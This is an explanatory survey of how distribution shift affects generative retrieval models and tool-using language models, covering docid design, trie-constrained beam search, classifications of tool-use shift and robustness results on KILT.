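# Distribution shift in generative retrieval and in tool use by language models

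## How models generate document identifiers and tool calls, and what distribution shift is

In generative retrieval, a language model searches a document collection by reading a query and writing out the identifier of a relevant document one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In tool use, a language model writes structured requests to outside software, such as a weather service or a database, and a separate program carries them out. Developers usually train both kinds of system on one set of examples and test them on others from the same source. Distribution shift means that the inputs or correct answers a system encounters later differ from those in the training examples, for example because users misspell words, new documents arrive, or a company renames a function in its software. Accuracy usually falls when this happens.

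### Giving every document an identifier

Tay, Tran and colleagues (2022) introduced the general form of generative retrieval in *Transformer Memory as a Differentiable Search Index*. A search engine ordinarily looks queries up in an index, a data structure that lists what each document contains. The Differentiable Search Index (DSI) replaces the separate index with a single network trained to generate a document identifier, or docid, directly from the text of a query. All information about the collection is stored in the network's weights. An earlier system, GENRE, from *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (De Cao, Izacard and colleagues, 2020), retrieved Wikipedia pages by generating their titles. DSI extended the idea to arbitrary identifiers, and so to documents without a useful name.

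The designer chooses the docids before training. Titles are the most natural choice; *Computed, not Memorized* (2026) also lists web addresses, substrings of the document and sets of terms. With docids made of text, the model can use what it already learned about language. When De Cao and colleagues trained GENRE to output numbers instead of names, its accuracy at deciding which Wikipedia page a passage refers to fell from 88.8% to 68.5%. But many documents have no well-formed or unique title, as *DiffuGR* (2025) points out.

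Tay and colleagues compared three numeric schemes. An atomic docid is a single new vocabulary item for each document, so that the model picks a document in one step. A naive string docid is an arbitrary number that the model spells out piece by piece. A semantic docid is also a string of digits, but the digits carry information: a clustering algorithm sorts the documents into ten groups by content, each document takes its group's number as its first digit, and the algorithm repeats the procedure inside every group of more than 100 documents. Documents on similar subjects therefore share their leading digits. On NQ320K, a collection of about 320,000 pairs of a real question and the Wikipedia article that answers it, the largest model put the right article first for 40.4% of questions with semantic docids, against 24.0% with atomic and 23.8% with naive ones. (The usual name for this measure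 is Hits@1 or Hit@1.)

Most recent numeric docids are learned codes. They start from an embedding, a list of numbers that an encoder network computes for each document, such that documents with similar content get similar lists. Residual quantisation turns the list into a short code in several steps. Each step has a codebook of reference vectors, picks the one nearest to whatever the earlier steps left over, and subtracts it:

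$$c_l = \arg\min_k \lVert r_{l-1} - \mu_{l,k} \rVert, \qquad r_l = r_{l-1} - \mu_{l,c_l},$$

where $r_0$ is the embedding, $\mu_{l,k}$ is entry $k$ of codebook $l$, and $c_l$ is the $l$-th element of the docid. Suppose the embedding were one number, 7.3, and the first codebook held 0, 5 and 10. The nearest entry is 5, the second in the book, so the first code is 2, and 2.3 remains. A second codebook of −2, 0 and 2 gives code 3 and leaves 0.3. The docid so far is (2, 3), and a third step would refine it. Product quantisation works differently: it cuts the embedding into slices and codes each slice on its own, so no element of the docid depends on the one before it. Randrianarivo, Renaud and Allal (2026), in *Disentangling Paradigm, Identifier, and Decoding in Generative Retrieval*, used 16 elements with 512 possible values each for both.

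Two documents can end up with the same code, and training cannot then separate them. Allal, Randrianarivo and Lamprier (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Semantic ID Spaces for Generative Information Retrieval*, trained small models on more than a hundred code designs and found that ranking quality collapsed once the number of distinct codes fell below about 90% of the number of documents. Above that threshold the choice of design mattered little, and 60 designs on one web-search collection scored within 4 points of each other on a 100-point scale. The usual procedures also fit the codes to the documents alone, without checking that a query still leads to the right code. *CARE* (2026) addresses this by training on pairs of queries and documents before quantising, and its codes are already used in an industrial video search system. *Learning to Tokenize for Generative Retrieval* (2023) goes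 further and trains a network to produce the docids themselves.

### Training the model to produce them

Training then ties the docids to text. Tay and colleagues used two kinds of example: the opening words of a document paired with its docid, which they call indexing, and a query paired with the docid of a document that answers it. Mixing the two worked much better than finishing the first before starting the second, and about 32 indexing examples to each query example worked well. The objective is the ordinary one for language models. For a query $q$ and a correct docid $y_1, \dots, y_M$, training minimises

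$$-\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log P(y_m \mid y_1, \dots, y_{m-1}, q),$$

which is to say that it raises the probability of each correct element given the query and the elements before it.

The contribution of the indexing examples seems to depend on the test set. Without them, DSI ranked the right article first for 0% of questions on a 100,000-pair version of the data. Randrianarivo and colleagues also left out document text, but their standard left-to-right model still reached 45% to 49% on NQ320K with learned codes. Much of this difference probably comes from the make-up of the test sets. The 100,000-pair version contains about 86,000 different documents, so most of its test articles have no training question. In the test set Randrianarivo and colleagues used, 78% of the questions have an answer that also answers a training question.

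That overlap matters because such models rely heavily on memory. Randrianarivo and colleagues also tried random codes, which carry no information about content, and these reached 83% to 90% of the Hit@1 of residual codes on NQ320K. A model can get a random code right only if it has learned which questions go with it. On the 22% of test questions whose article had never been a training answer, Hit@1 was 2% to 3% with product-quantised codes and zero with random ones. Training on document text would presumably raise these scores, but the result shows how much a good average can depend on test questions that resemble the training questions.

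### Writing out a valid docid

At search time, a docid's score is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. Scoring every docid for every query would be too slow for a large collection (Wikipedia has about six million titles), so systems use beam search, which extends several partial docids at once and keeps only the highest-scoring few at each step. Beam search adds the tokens' log-probabilities, which ranks docids in the same order as multiplying their probabilities. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) describes this procedure for current systems.

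Without constraints, the model can generate a string that belongs to no document. A trie, or prefix tree, prevents this by storing all valid docids by their shared beginnings and allowing only tokens that can continue a valid docid. Suppose a catalogue has three pages, "Leonardo da Vinci", "Leonardo DiCaprio" and "Mona Lisa", each word is one token, and the search keeps the two highest-scoring partial titles at each step. The query asks who painted a certain portrait. The trie allows only "Leonardo" and "Mona" as first words, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. After "Leonardo", it gives "da" 0.7 and "DiCaprio" 0.1. After "Mona", it gives "Lisa" 0.9. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives scores of 0.42 for "Leonardo da", 0.06 for "Leonardo DiCaprio" and 0.27 for "Mona Lisa", so "Leonardo DiCaprio" drops out. The trie allows only "Vinci" after "Leonardo da",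 and the search returns "Leonardo da Vinci" first and "Mona Lisa" second.

The technique is older than DSI. *An end-to-end Generative Retrieval Method for Sponsored Search Engine* (2019) used it to turn search queries into advertising keywords from a closed list. De Cao and colleagues stored all Wikipedia titles in a trie of about 600 megabytes. With all of Wikipedia as candidates, the trie raised GENRE's average score on six datasets from 79.6 to 85.1. Tay and colleagues did not use a trie and left open how much one might help. A trie guarantees that the document exists, but not that it is relevant, and if a relevant docid drops out at an early step, later steps cannot recover it.

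### The two established alternatives

BM25 is a standard word-matching formula that needs no training. It uses an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. It scores a document higher when the query's words occur in it often, when those words are rare in the collection, and when the document is short. It works poorly when the query and the document express the same idea in different words.

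Dense retrieval uses one encoder to turn the query into a vector and another (or the same one) to turn each document into a vector in advance. The system then returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. Training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of other pairs farther apart. The method can match a question to an answer that shares none of its words, but it has to store a vector for every document. De Cao and colleagues report that the dense retriever DPR took up 70.9 gigabytes for Wikipedia, while GENRE took up 2.1.

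The generative approach compares well on familiar data. On NQ320K, DSI with 11 billion parameters ranked the right article first for 40.4% of questions, compared with 24.3% for a dense retriever of the same size and 11.6% for BM25. DSI's lead over the dense retriever shrinks to three points (70.3% against 67.3%) when the right article only has to appear in the top ten. Natural Questions, the source of the data, is also hard for word-matching methods such as BM25, and Tay and colleagues left larger collections to later work.

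### A tool call, step by step

Suppose someone asks an assistant about the weather in Paris. The model's weights don't contain current temperatures, so it needs a tool. This example comes from *Function calling*, OpenAI's guide for developers, and other providers' systems work in much the same way.

The developer first supplies a tool description, which consists of a name (`get_weather`), a sentence on what the tool does, and a schema that lists the arguments and their types. In one version of the example, the schema requires a location, as text, and a unit, either Celsius or Fahrenheit. OpenAI's system inserts this description into the prompt in a syntax the model was trained on.

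The model now reads the description and the question together, and either answers directly or writes a tool call. If several tools are available, it also has to choose among them. OpenAI advises developers to start with few tools available, suggesting fewer than 20 as a soft limit, because accuracy is higher with fewer tools. In this example the choice is easy, and the model writes the name `get_weather`.

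The model then fills in the arguments. It takes the location from the question, but it has to infer the unit from context because the user never mentioned one. A call can therefore name the right tool but have a wrong argument.

The model never runs anything itself, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* stresses. The developer's application (or, for some tools, the provider's server) reads the call, runs the code and adds the result to the conversation. This result is the observation, in this case a temperature of 25 and the unit C.

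After receiving the observation, the model either writes the final answer, that it is 25 °C in Paris, or makes another call. It would need a second lookup to compare Paris with Bogotá, and it might need to correct a call that returned an error message. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the cycle as a policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, the probability of action $a_t$ given the history $h_t = (q, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$, where $q$ is the request, each $a$ is an earlier call and each $o$ is the observation that followed it. A wrong early call therefore becomes part of the input to every later call.

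Developers train models for these tasks in two main ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further to imitate example outputs, such as correct docids or calls, by raising the probability of each example token at its position. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model make its own attempts and rewards those that turn out well. Lv and colleagues, for instance, rewarded a tool-using model for correct final answers and well-formed output, without showing it which calls to make.

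A docid and a tool call are both short symbolic strings that a language model generates. Each is useful only if it matches an entry in a catalogue outside the model, which is a list of documents for a docid and a set of functions with their permitted arguments for a tool call. A string can fail by matching nothing or by matching the wrong entry. Rules on the output, such as a trie or a schema, protect mainly against the first kind of failure.

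A generative retriever learns its documents in training, whereas a tool-using model ordinarily reads its tools in the prompt and can in principle use one it has never seen. Some designs give each tool its own vocabulary item, which stores this knowledge in the weights instead. In practice, familiarity still matters. Anthropic publishes fixed descriptions for a few common tools, such as a text editor, and trains its Claude models on thousands of successful runs with them. According to the company, Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing. Anthropic gives no figures, but in advising developers, it assumes that changing a tool's description can reduce accuracy even if the tool's function stays the same.

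### What distribution shift means

Researchers usually test a model on data held back from training. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Generative Information Retrieval Models*, observe that researchers in generative retrieval often assume that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Such test data are called in-distribution, while data from a different distribution are called out-of-distribution, or OOD. Lv and colleagues describe a similar practice in tool-use research, where the functions, their formats and the way they respond stay the same from training to test.

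Let $x$ be an input and $y$ the right output. The distribution of examples is then a joint distribution with two factors:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x).$$

$P(x)$ describes how often each input occurs, and $P(y \mid x)$ describes which output is right for a given input. Either distribution can shift.

In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y \mid x)$ does not. This happens, for example, when a dictation program trained on recordings from quiet offices is used in cars. The recordings sound different, but the correct transcript of any given recording stays the same. The shift would not affect a program that had learned the right output for every possible input, but real models learn from a limited sample and make more errors on inputs that were rare in it.

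Concept shift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$. For example, the correct answer to "How much is a stamp for a letter?" changes when the post office raises its prices, though the question stays the same. Even a model that learned its training data perfectly would then give the wrong answer.

Under task shift, the kind of problem changes, and both factors may change with it. For example, a librarian used to finding books that answer readers' questions might be asked to find evidence for or against a claim in a newspaper. Both the requests and the standard for a good result would then be different.

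Whether a change is concept shift or covariate shift depends on what counts as the input. If a developer renames `get_weather` to `fetch_forecast`, the same question about Paris now requires a different call, so the change is concept shift if the input is only the question. But the model's full input includes the tool description, which has also changed. The rule relating that full input to the correct call is the same as before, so the change is covariate shift, and a model that uses the description correctly can handle it. A generative retriever's input doesn't include a list of documents. When a new article becomes the best answer to an old query, the correct docid changes while the input stays the same, which is concept shift.

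## Kinds of shift and how the loss is measured

Researchers usually classify shifts by which part of the system changes, such as the query, the document collection or a tool, because these parts are easy to vary in an experiment. But research groups divide the system differently, and some use the same word for different parts.

### Four scenarios for retrieval

Liu and colleagues define four scenarios for document retrieval and give a formula for the score that each one measures. Let $f$ be a model that has learned from examples with distribution $\mathcal{G}$. Given a query $q$ and a collection $D$, it produces a ranking $\pi(q, D, f)$, and a measure $M$ compares this ranking with labels $y$ that record how relevant each document is. The in-distribution score is the average of $M$ over new examples from the same distribution:

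$$\mathbb{E}_{(q,D,y)\sim\mathcal{G}}\; M(\pi(q, D, f), y).$$

With *query variations*, users express the same need differently, for example with a spelling mistake. A function $v$ rewrites each query, while the collection and the labels stay as they were:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(q,D,y)\sim\mathcal{G}}\; M(\pi(v(q), D, f), y).$$

With *unseen query types*, the task and the collection stay the same, but the queries $q'$ and their labels $y'$ come from a new distribution $\mathcal{G}'_Q$. A model that learned from questions typed into a search engine might have to handle trivia questions:

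$$\mathbb{E}_{(q',D,y')\sim\mathcal{G}'_Q}\; M(\pi(q', D, f), y').$$

With *unseen tasks*, the whole example comes from a dataset for another task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(\tilde q,\tilde D,\tilde y)\sim\tilde{\mathcal{G}}_T}\; M(\pi(\tilde q, \tilde D, f), \tilde y).$$

With *corpus expansion*, the collection grows from $D$ to $D^n$, and users start to ask about the new documents:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(q^n,D^n,y^n)}\; M(\pi(q^n, D^n, f), y^n).$$

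(In the published formula, the subscript of this last expectation still lists the old query, collection and labels, which looks like a slip.) *On the Robustness of Generative Retrieval Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, defined only the first three scenarios. None of the three covers changes to the documents themselves, which matter a great deal for a model that stores its collection in its weights.

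The formula for query variations keeps the old labels, which is valid only if the rewritten query means the same thing. Liu and colleagues write that the relevant document usually stays the same. But one of their rewriting methods swaps two words at random, and another replaces words with near neighbours in a vector space. If a rewrite changes the meaning, a model can score lower for answering the new query correctly.

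### Three classifications for tool use

A tool-using model works in a loop of calls and results, so a change can enter at more points. Lv and colleagues, who call their problem setting OpenAgent, distinguish four dimensions:

- A query shift changes what users ask for or how they phrase it.
- An action-space shift changes the tools. A developer may rename a function that works as before, keep a familiar name but change the documented behaviour, or merge, split and reorder tools that depend on one another.
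- An observation shift changes what tools return, for example a new format, an error, an empty result or an instruction to use another tool.
- A joint domain shift changes all of these together but preserves the underlying steps of the solution. In their example, a model trained on address queries has to handle medical registrations.

A shift can also spread, because every call and result feeds into later ones. Lv and colleagues regard this cascade as the main difference between tool use and systems that give one answer to one input.

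*DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares benchmarks with its own model's training data on five factors. *Task* covers the requests users make. *Tool pool* is all the tools in a benchmark, and *toolset* is the tools available for a particular task. *Protocol* is the format of a call, such as a structured function call or a raw web request. *Environment* is the software in which the calls run. The environment shifts when calls start to have lasting effects, for example when one call edits a file that a later call reads.

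For GAIA, a benchmark of general research questions, only the task and the toolset are new, because the training pool already contained tools for searching the web. For MedAgentBench, in which a model works with an electronic health record system, all five factors are new. Every out-of-distribution benchmark in the comparison changes at least two factors, so a low score isn't enough to tell which one caused it.

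The in-distribution test in *DIVE* also includes combinations of tools that did not appear in training. For each task, Chen and colleagues sample 15 to 50 tools from the same pool of 373 that they used in training. A new combination is still a draw from the training distribution, so an input can be new without being out-of-distribution.

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Simulation Lies*, built RobustBench-TC, a benchmark with 22 types of artificial disturbance. They matched each type to a bug report from a software project or to a published study of the failure. Their classification uses the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of an agent that acts on incomplete information. The agent receives observations, chooses actions that change a hidden state, and earns rewards. RobustBench-TC has four components:

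- Observation (four types): typing errors or a rewording in the user's query, and rewordings of the tool or argument descriptions.
- Action (six types): an extra tool that competes with the right one. In five of the six types, it has the same name.
- Reward (six types): misleading descriptions, response times or names that could push the model towards the wrong tool, such as a wrong tool whose name ends in `_Fast`.
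- Transition (six types): an error message in place of the result of the model's first call, such as a notice that the call timed out.

Zhou and colleagues' RobustBench-TC uses "observation" for everything the model reads, including the user's query, while Lv and colleagues' OpenAgent uses it only for what a tool returns. A typing error in a query is an observation perturbation in RobustBench-TC but a query shift in OpenAgent, and a timeout is a transition perturbation in RobustBench-TC but an observation shift in OpenAgent. The term "reward" can also mislead, because the rule for scoring a call stays the same and only the text that helps the model choose between tools changes.

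A model's scores on individual shifts may not predict its performance when several occur together, as they would after a large software update. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) sorts perturbations by the stage of a tool call they affect. It includes 15,456 test cases with one family of perturbation each and a smaller number with mixtures. Its results show that robustness to a mixture cannot be inferred from the weaker of its parts alone.

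### Matching the categories to the general kinds of shift

The table below matches these 17 categories with covariate, concept and task shift. The matching is inferred from the definitions and does not appear in any of the papers. It assumes that a tool-using model's prompt contains current tool descriptions.

| Classification | What changes | Nearest general kind | Where the match breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
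| Liu and colleagues | Query variations | Covariate | A rewrite that changes the meaning makes the old label wrong |
| | Unseen query types | Covariate | Datasets may define relevance differently, which adds concept shift |
| | Unseen tasks | Task | Formally covariate if the input's format always identifies the task |
| | Corpus expansion | Concept, for generative retrieval | Covariate for dense retrieval, which searches vectors of the new documents |
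| Lv and colleagues | Query | Covariate | If a request lacks necessary information, the right output is a refusal, which training may never have included |
| | Action space | Covariate | Concept if the weights store the tools |
| | Observation | Covariate | The model's own calls influence which results it sees |
| | Joint domain | Task | The steps of the solution carry over |
| Chen and colleagues | Task | Covariate or task | One factor covers both new wording and new kinds of problem |
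| | Tool pool | Covariate | Concept if the weights store the tools |
| | Toolset | Covariate | No shift at all if training sampled toolsets in the same way |
| | Protocol | Covariate | Concept if the prompt does not explain the new format |
| | Environment | No clear match | The effect of a call changes, and $P(x, y)$ has no term for effects |
| Zhou and colleagues | Observation | Covariate | A rewording may change the meaning |
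| | Action | Covariate | Two tools with the same name can make the right call ambiguous |
| | Reward | Covariate | The name suggests concept shift, but the scoring rule is constant |
| | Transition | Covariate, from the second call on | The same call now has a different effect |

Task shift is the least clear-cut of the general kinds. In entity linking, the input is a passage with one name marked, and the task is to decide which Wikipedia page the name refers to. No ordinary question looks like this, so a single rule could give the right page for every question and every marked passage, and moving from one task to the other would change only $P(x)$. The label "task shift" still makes sense in practice, because a model trained only on questions has no examples from which to infer how the rule applies to marked passages. Two tasks would conflict outright only if the same text could occur in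 both with different right answers. For example, given the same bare sentence, fact checking might require a page with evidence for it, while a dialogue system might require a page with material for a reply.

With unseen query types, the standard of relevance can change along with the queries. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two translators whose education gave them slightly different definitions of a good translation. People who label search results may likewise differ over what counts as relevant. When a model trained on one dataset does badly on another, some of the loss may come from this difference, even if both datasets nominally belong to the same task.

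None of the four classifications has a separate category for label shift, which the same work defines as a change in $P(y)$ while $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. In retrieval, $y$ is a document, so label shift means that some documents become more popular while people continue to search for each one in the same words. Suppose that 70% of the people who type "mercury" want the page on the element and 30% want the page on the planet. A spacecraft then reaches the planet, and five times as many people want the planet's page. The ratio of people who want the element to people who want the planet becomes 0.7 to 1.5, so about 68% now want the planet. The planet's page is now the best answer to "mercury", although the query and the documents are the same as before.

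### Knowledge in the input and knowledge in the weights

A change to the catalogue of tools or documents, like the renaming of the weather function, is covariate shift for a model that receives the catalogue as input and concept shift for a model that has stored it in its weights. The right output follows $P(y \mid q, k)$, where $q$ is the request and $k$ the current catalogue. When $k$ changes to $k'$, the first model receives $(q, k')$ and can apply the same rule, while the second still receives only $q$ and answers according to $k$.

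In one test designed by Lv and colleagues, a tool multiplies a value by 0.5 during training, but its description at test time gives the factor as 0.1. Its interface stays the same. For a value of 40, the correct result changes from 20 to 4, and the prompt contains everything a model needs to get this right. If the model had instead learned the tool as a vocabulary item with no description, the request would look exactly as it did in training, and the model couldn't determine the new answer from the prompt.

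Whether a remedy can work depends on whether the shift is covariate shift or concept shift. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* describes a standard correction for covariate shift, which weights each training example by $P_{\text{test}}(x) / P_{\text{train}}(x)$ so that inputs common in the test count for more. The correction can't account for a tool that did not exist during training, because inputs involving it have a training probability of zero. More varied training can still help if it teaches the model to rely on tool descriptions. Under concept shift, reweighting old examples only reinforces outdated answers, so the developer has to change the model's weights or put the missing information in the input.

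Real systems don't always fit one category. A model may have the new description in its prompt and still follow the old rule because the tool's name is familiar. The shift is then covariate by definition, but the errors look like those of a model that stores its tools in its weights. Conversely, if a company changes how a function behaves and forgets to update the documentation, the prompt is out of date too, and even a model that follows the prompt perfectly faces concept shift until a tool result reveals the change. A generative retriever with a trie is a mixed case. An operator can add new docids to the trie without retraining, which makes the new documents possible outputs, but the weights still contain no information about their contents.

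### Measuring the loss

Liu and colleagues measure retrieval on KILT, a collection of eleven datasets for five tasks, all of which use Wikipedia pages as evidence. Their measure is R-precision. If a query has $R$ relevant pages, and $r$ of them are among the model's top $R$ results, then

$$\text{R-precision} = \frac{r}{R}.$$

Under R-precision, a query with two relevant pages scores 50% if only one of them is in the top two results. When there is only one relevant page, R-precision is the same as Hits@1.

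They express the loss as a relative drop:

$$DR_{OOD} = \frac{P_{OOD} - P_{IID}}{P_{IID}}.$$

For unseen tasks, $P_{IID}$ is the score of a model trained on the task it is tested on, and $P_{OOD}$ is the score of a model trained on a different task. A value of −50% means $P_{OOD}$ is half of $P_{IID}$, and values closer to zero indicate greater robustness.

This measure can rank models misleadingly when one of them starts from a very low score. The table below gives entity linking results for DPR, a dense retriever, and for BART, a language model that Liu and colleagues trained to generate page titles.

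| Model | Trained on entity linking | Trained on question answering | Loss in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 | −71.4% |
| BART | 90.1 | 9.8 | 80.3 | −89.1% |

BART scores about 16 times higher than DPR after the shift, even though DPR is more robust by relative drop. DPR had hardly learned entity linking. Even with training on the task, it scored below BM25, which reached 3.5 without any training. DPR's scores are also so small that rounding to one decimal place alone means its relative drop could be anywhere from about 68% to 74%. Loss in points is misleading too, because DPR started at 2.1 and couldn't lose more than that. A fair comparison needs the scores before and after the shift and, where possible, the score of a method that needs no training.

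The baseline also differs between scenarios. For unseen tasks, the relative drop compares two models on the same queries. For query variations, it compares one model's scores on two versions of the same queries. For corpus expansion, it compares scores on two separate sets of queries, one about the old pages and one about the new, and these sets may differ in difficulty. On slot filling, where the system must find the page that supplies a missing fact, even BM25 falls from 55.7 to 46.7 between the two sets, though it has no training that could become outdated. Some of the drop in the trained models may therefore be unrelated to their training.

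Tool-use researchers more often report differences in accuracy. Zhou and colleagues subtract the average accuracy under a group of perturbations from the accuracy on clean tasks. They write that reward perturbations reduce accuracy by roughly 40%, meaning 40 percentage points. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 70.9% of the clean tasks and lost 32.6 points under reward perturbations, a drop of 46% by Liu and colleagues' formula. The clean set has only 199 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval around each gap is about ±7 points, so small differences between models may be noise. Zhou and colleagues also report retention, the share of clean accuracy that remains under perturbation, but they exclude transition perturbations from it.

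Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model recovers from an error or repeats it, so Lv and colleagues also measure the proportion of invalid calls, the average number of calls per solvable task, and an exploration score of $e^{-(n-1)}$, where $n$ is the number of times the model makes the same failing attempt. A model that changes course after one failure scores 1, while one that makes the same failing attempt twice scores 0.37, and three times 0.14. For tasks with no solution, they count how often the model correctly refuses. A relative drop would make little sense there, because the training tasks were all solvable and there is no earlier refusal rate to compare with.

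Chen and colleagues mainly test models on the same unfamiliar benchmarks before and after training. This can show that training helped, but not how much performance the models lost to the shift, because none of them had a version trained on the benchmark's own distribution.

### Checking that a test is out of distribution

A test is out of distribution only relative to particular training data, and a modern language model has at least two sets of it, a huge body of general text for pretraining and examples of the task for fine-tuning. Researchers usually control only the fine-tuning data. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers in language processing test generalisation, points out that the training data of large models is often not public, so outsiders can't check whether supposedly new test material was in it. Nor can they easily remove the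 material and retrain the model, because of the cost. The review adds that studies which fine-tune on some tasks and test on others could at least monitor how their fine-tuning and test data relate, but that few do.

Overlap between a model's pretraining and the test conditions would make the measured loss too small. To test corpus expansion, Liu and colleagues treated 60% of Wikipedia's pages as the original collection and the other 40% as new, and removed fine-tuning examples that relied on the new pages. But one of their models, CorpusBrain, had already gone through pretraining designed to encode the whole collection in its weights. Unless that pretraining also left out the 40%, those pages were new only to the fine-tuning stage. Unseen tasks raise a similar doubt. Liu and colleagues suggest that generative models cope relatively well with slot filling because its format resembles the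 pretraining tasks of the underlying language models. If so, the task was not entirely unfamiliar. A test set that is simply harder than the training set would make the measured loss too large.

Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by creating inputs that are very unlikely to occur in any training text. In one test, Lv and colleagues replace tool names with random identifiers such as `Tool_2A3D`. This method works for names, but less well for whole tasks or subjects.

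Another approach is to measure how far the test data are from the training data. Lupart, Formal and Clinchant (2023) split the queries in MS MARCO, a large web-search dataset, by meaning, by intent and by length, to train on one part and test on another. They also measured how much vocabulary the training and test queries shared. Performance dropped more when the overlap was smaller, which supports the claim that these were real shifts of different sizes. However, this check covers only the queries used to train the retriever, not the text used to pretrain the underlying language model.

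## Reworded, misspelled and translated queries in generative retrieval

People who want the same document rarely type the same query. They misspell words, leave some out, choose synonyms or write in another language. The right document usually stays the same, so these changes are covariate shift. In published experiments, generative retrievers lose from about 2% to more than 90% of their score, depending on the change, the queries and the model.

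### How a document drops out of the search

Beam search keeps only a few partial docids at each step. Once it drops a document's prefix (the opening part of its docid), it cannot retrieve that document, however well the rest of the docid fits the query. Researchers call this prefix pruning.

Suppose that docids have two tokens, that the first token can be A, B or C, and that the search keeps two prefixes. For a misspelled query, the model gives these probabilities:

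| First token | Probability | Best second token | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

The best document under C has the highest product, but C ranks third after the first step, so the search drops it and returns the document under A instead. A trie doesn't prevent this, because all three tokens lead to real documents.

Now suppose the correctly spelled query gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30, with the same second-token probabilities. C is kept because it comes second, and its document ranks first with 0.285. The typing error lowered C's probability by only 0.1, and the model would still have ranked the document first for the misspelled query if it had scored every docid. In dense retrieval, a similar error moves the query's vector a little, and the document might drop from first place to fourth, but it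 would still be in the list and a later ranking stage could move it back up.

*Planning Ahead in Generative Retrieval* (Zeng, Luo and Zamani, 2024) explains why beam search works better for ordinary text than for docids. A translation system that drops one good word can usually continue with another, because many translations are acceptable. A document has only one docid, so if beam search drops the beginning of that docid, it can no longer retrieve the document.

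Better training cannot remove the problem entirely. The probability of a first token is the sum of the probabilities of all docids that begin with it, so a token that leads to many mediocre documents can be more probable than one that leads to a single excellent document. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval* that this can happen even when the model's probabilities are exactly right. In their theorem, a few relevant documents are scattered among a very large number of irrelevant ones, and the search keeps as many first tokens as there are relevant documents. The most probable token then almost certainly leads to a relevant document, but the search keeps at most about half of the tokens that do.

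Wu and colleagues also checked this on MS MARCO, with 8.8 million passages and 256 possible first codes. For each query, they counted the 50 passages that a strong ranking model scored highest as relevant. The 50 most probable first codes included only 54% to 68% of the codes that led to a relevant passage, depending on the set of queries. These figures are approximate because the ranking model scored only 10,000 passages per query and they extrapolated the rest.

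A wider beam helps but takes longer. Zeng and colleagues tested RIPOR, an earlier generative retriever trained specifically to score prefixes well. Even with a beam of 1,000, it was less accurate than when it scored every passage in the collection.

### The KILT experiments

The KILT study by Liu and colleagues is the first broad comparison of generative and other retrievers under changed queries. It compares BM25 and DPR with two models that generate page titles, BART and CorpusBrain. DPR is trained to distinguish the right page from the pages for other queries in the same batch and from a few wrong pages that BM25 ranks highly. CorpusBrain's additional pretraining uses sentences, opening paragraphs and hyperlinks from Wikipedia as queries.

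Liu and colleagues trained DPR, BART and CorpusBrain separately on each dataset. Three of KILT's eleven datasets have no training pages, which leaves eight for the in-distribution comparison. The scores below are R-precision in percent.

| Dataset | Task | BM25 | DPR | BART | CorpusBrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Dialogue | 27.5 | 25.2 | 50.7 | 55.0 |
| AIDA CoNLL-YAGO | Entity linking | 3.5 | 2.1 | 90.1 | 90.7 |
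| FEVER | Fact checking | 50.1 | 52.9 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| Natural Questions | Question answering | 25.8 | 53.9 | 48.9 | 57.6 |
| HotpotQA | Question answering | 44.0 | 26.1 | 41.6 | 50.7 |
| TriviaQA | Question answering | 29.4 | 42.8 | 64.4 | 70.9 |
| T-REx | Slot filling | 58.6 | 13.5 | 74.4 | 75.7 |
| Zero Shot RE | Slot filling | 66.4 | 28.4 | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Average | | 38.2 | 30.6 | 68.0 | 72.5 |

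On average, the generative models, BART and CorpusBrain, score much higher than BM25 and DPR. Only CorpusBrain outperforms both on every dataset, though Liu and colleagues write that both generative models do. BART scores below DPR on Natural Questions and below BM25 on HotpotQA.

The researchers tested query variations on FEVER, a set of claims to verify, and Natural Questions, because all the systems do reasonably well on both. They altered each query in four ways. For "who wrote most of the declaration of independence", the misspelled version has "wreit", the paraphrase has "authored", and the reordered version begins "who declaration most of the wrote". The fourth alteration removes stop words, common words such as "the" and "of". The table gives R-precision after each change, with the relative drop in brackets.

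| Dataset and model | Original | Misspelling | Stop words removed | Two words swapped | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER: BM25 | 50.1 | 31.8 (−37%) | 49.2 (−2%) | no effect | 39.5 (−21%) |
| FEVER: DPR | 52.9 | 24.1 (−54%) | 32.4 (−39%) | 22.3 (−58%) | 34.8 (−34%) |
| FEVER: BART | 79.6 | 20.7 (−74%) | 38.3 (−52%) | 22.1 (−72%) | 34.7 (−56%) |
| FEVER: CorpusBrain | 81.4 | 26.0 (−68%) | 41.8 (−49%) | 27.7 (−66%) | 40.6 (−50%) |
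| Natural Questions: BM25 | 25.8 | 20.5 (−21%) | 25.4 (−2%) | no effect | 22.1 (−14%) |
| Natural Questions: DPR | 53.9 | 25.6 (−53%) | 31.8 (−41%) | 31.0 (−42%) | 44.6 (−17%) |
| Natural Questions: BART | 48.9 | 26.2 (−46%) | 39.1 (−20%) | 32.8 (−33%) | 43.4 (−11%) |
| Natural Questions: CorpusBrain | 57.6 | 28.1 (−51%) | 39.2 (−32%) | 36.1 (−37%) | 50.1 (−13%) |

BM25 ignores word order, so swapping words cannot change its results.

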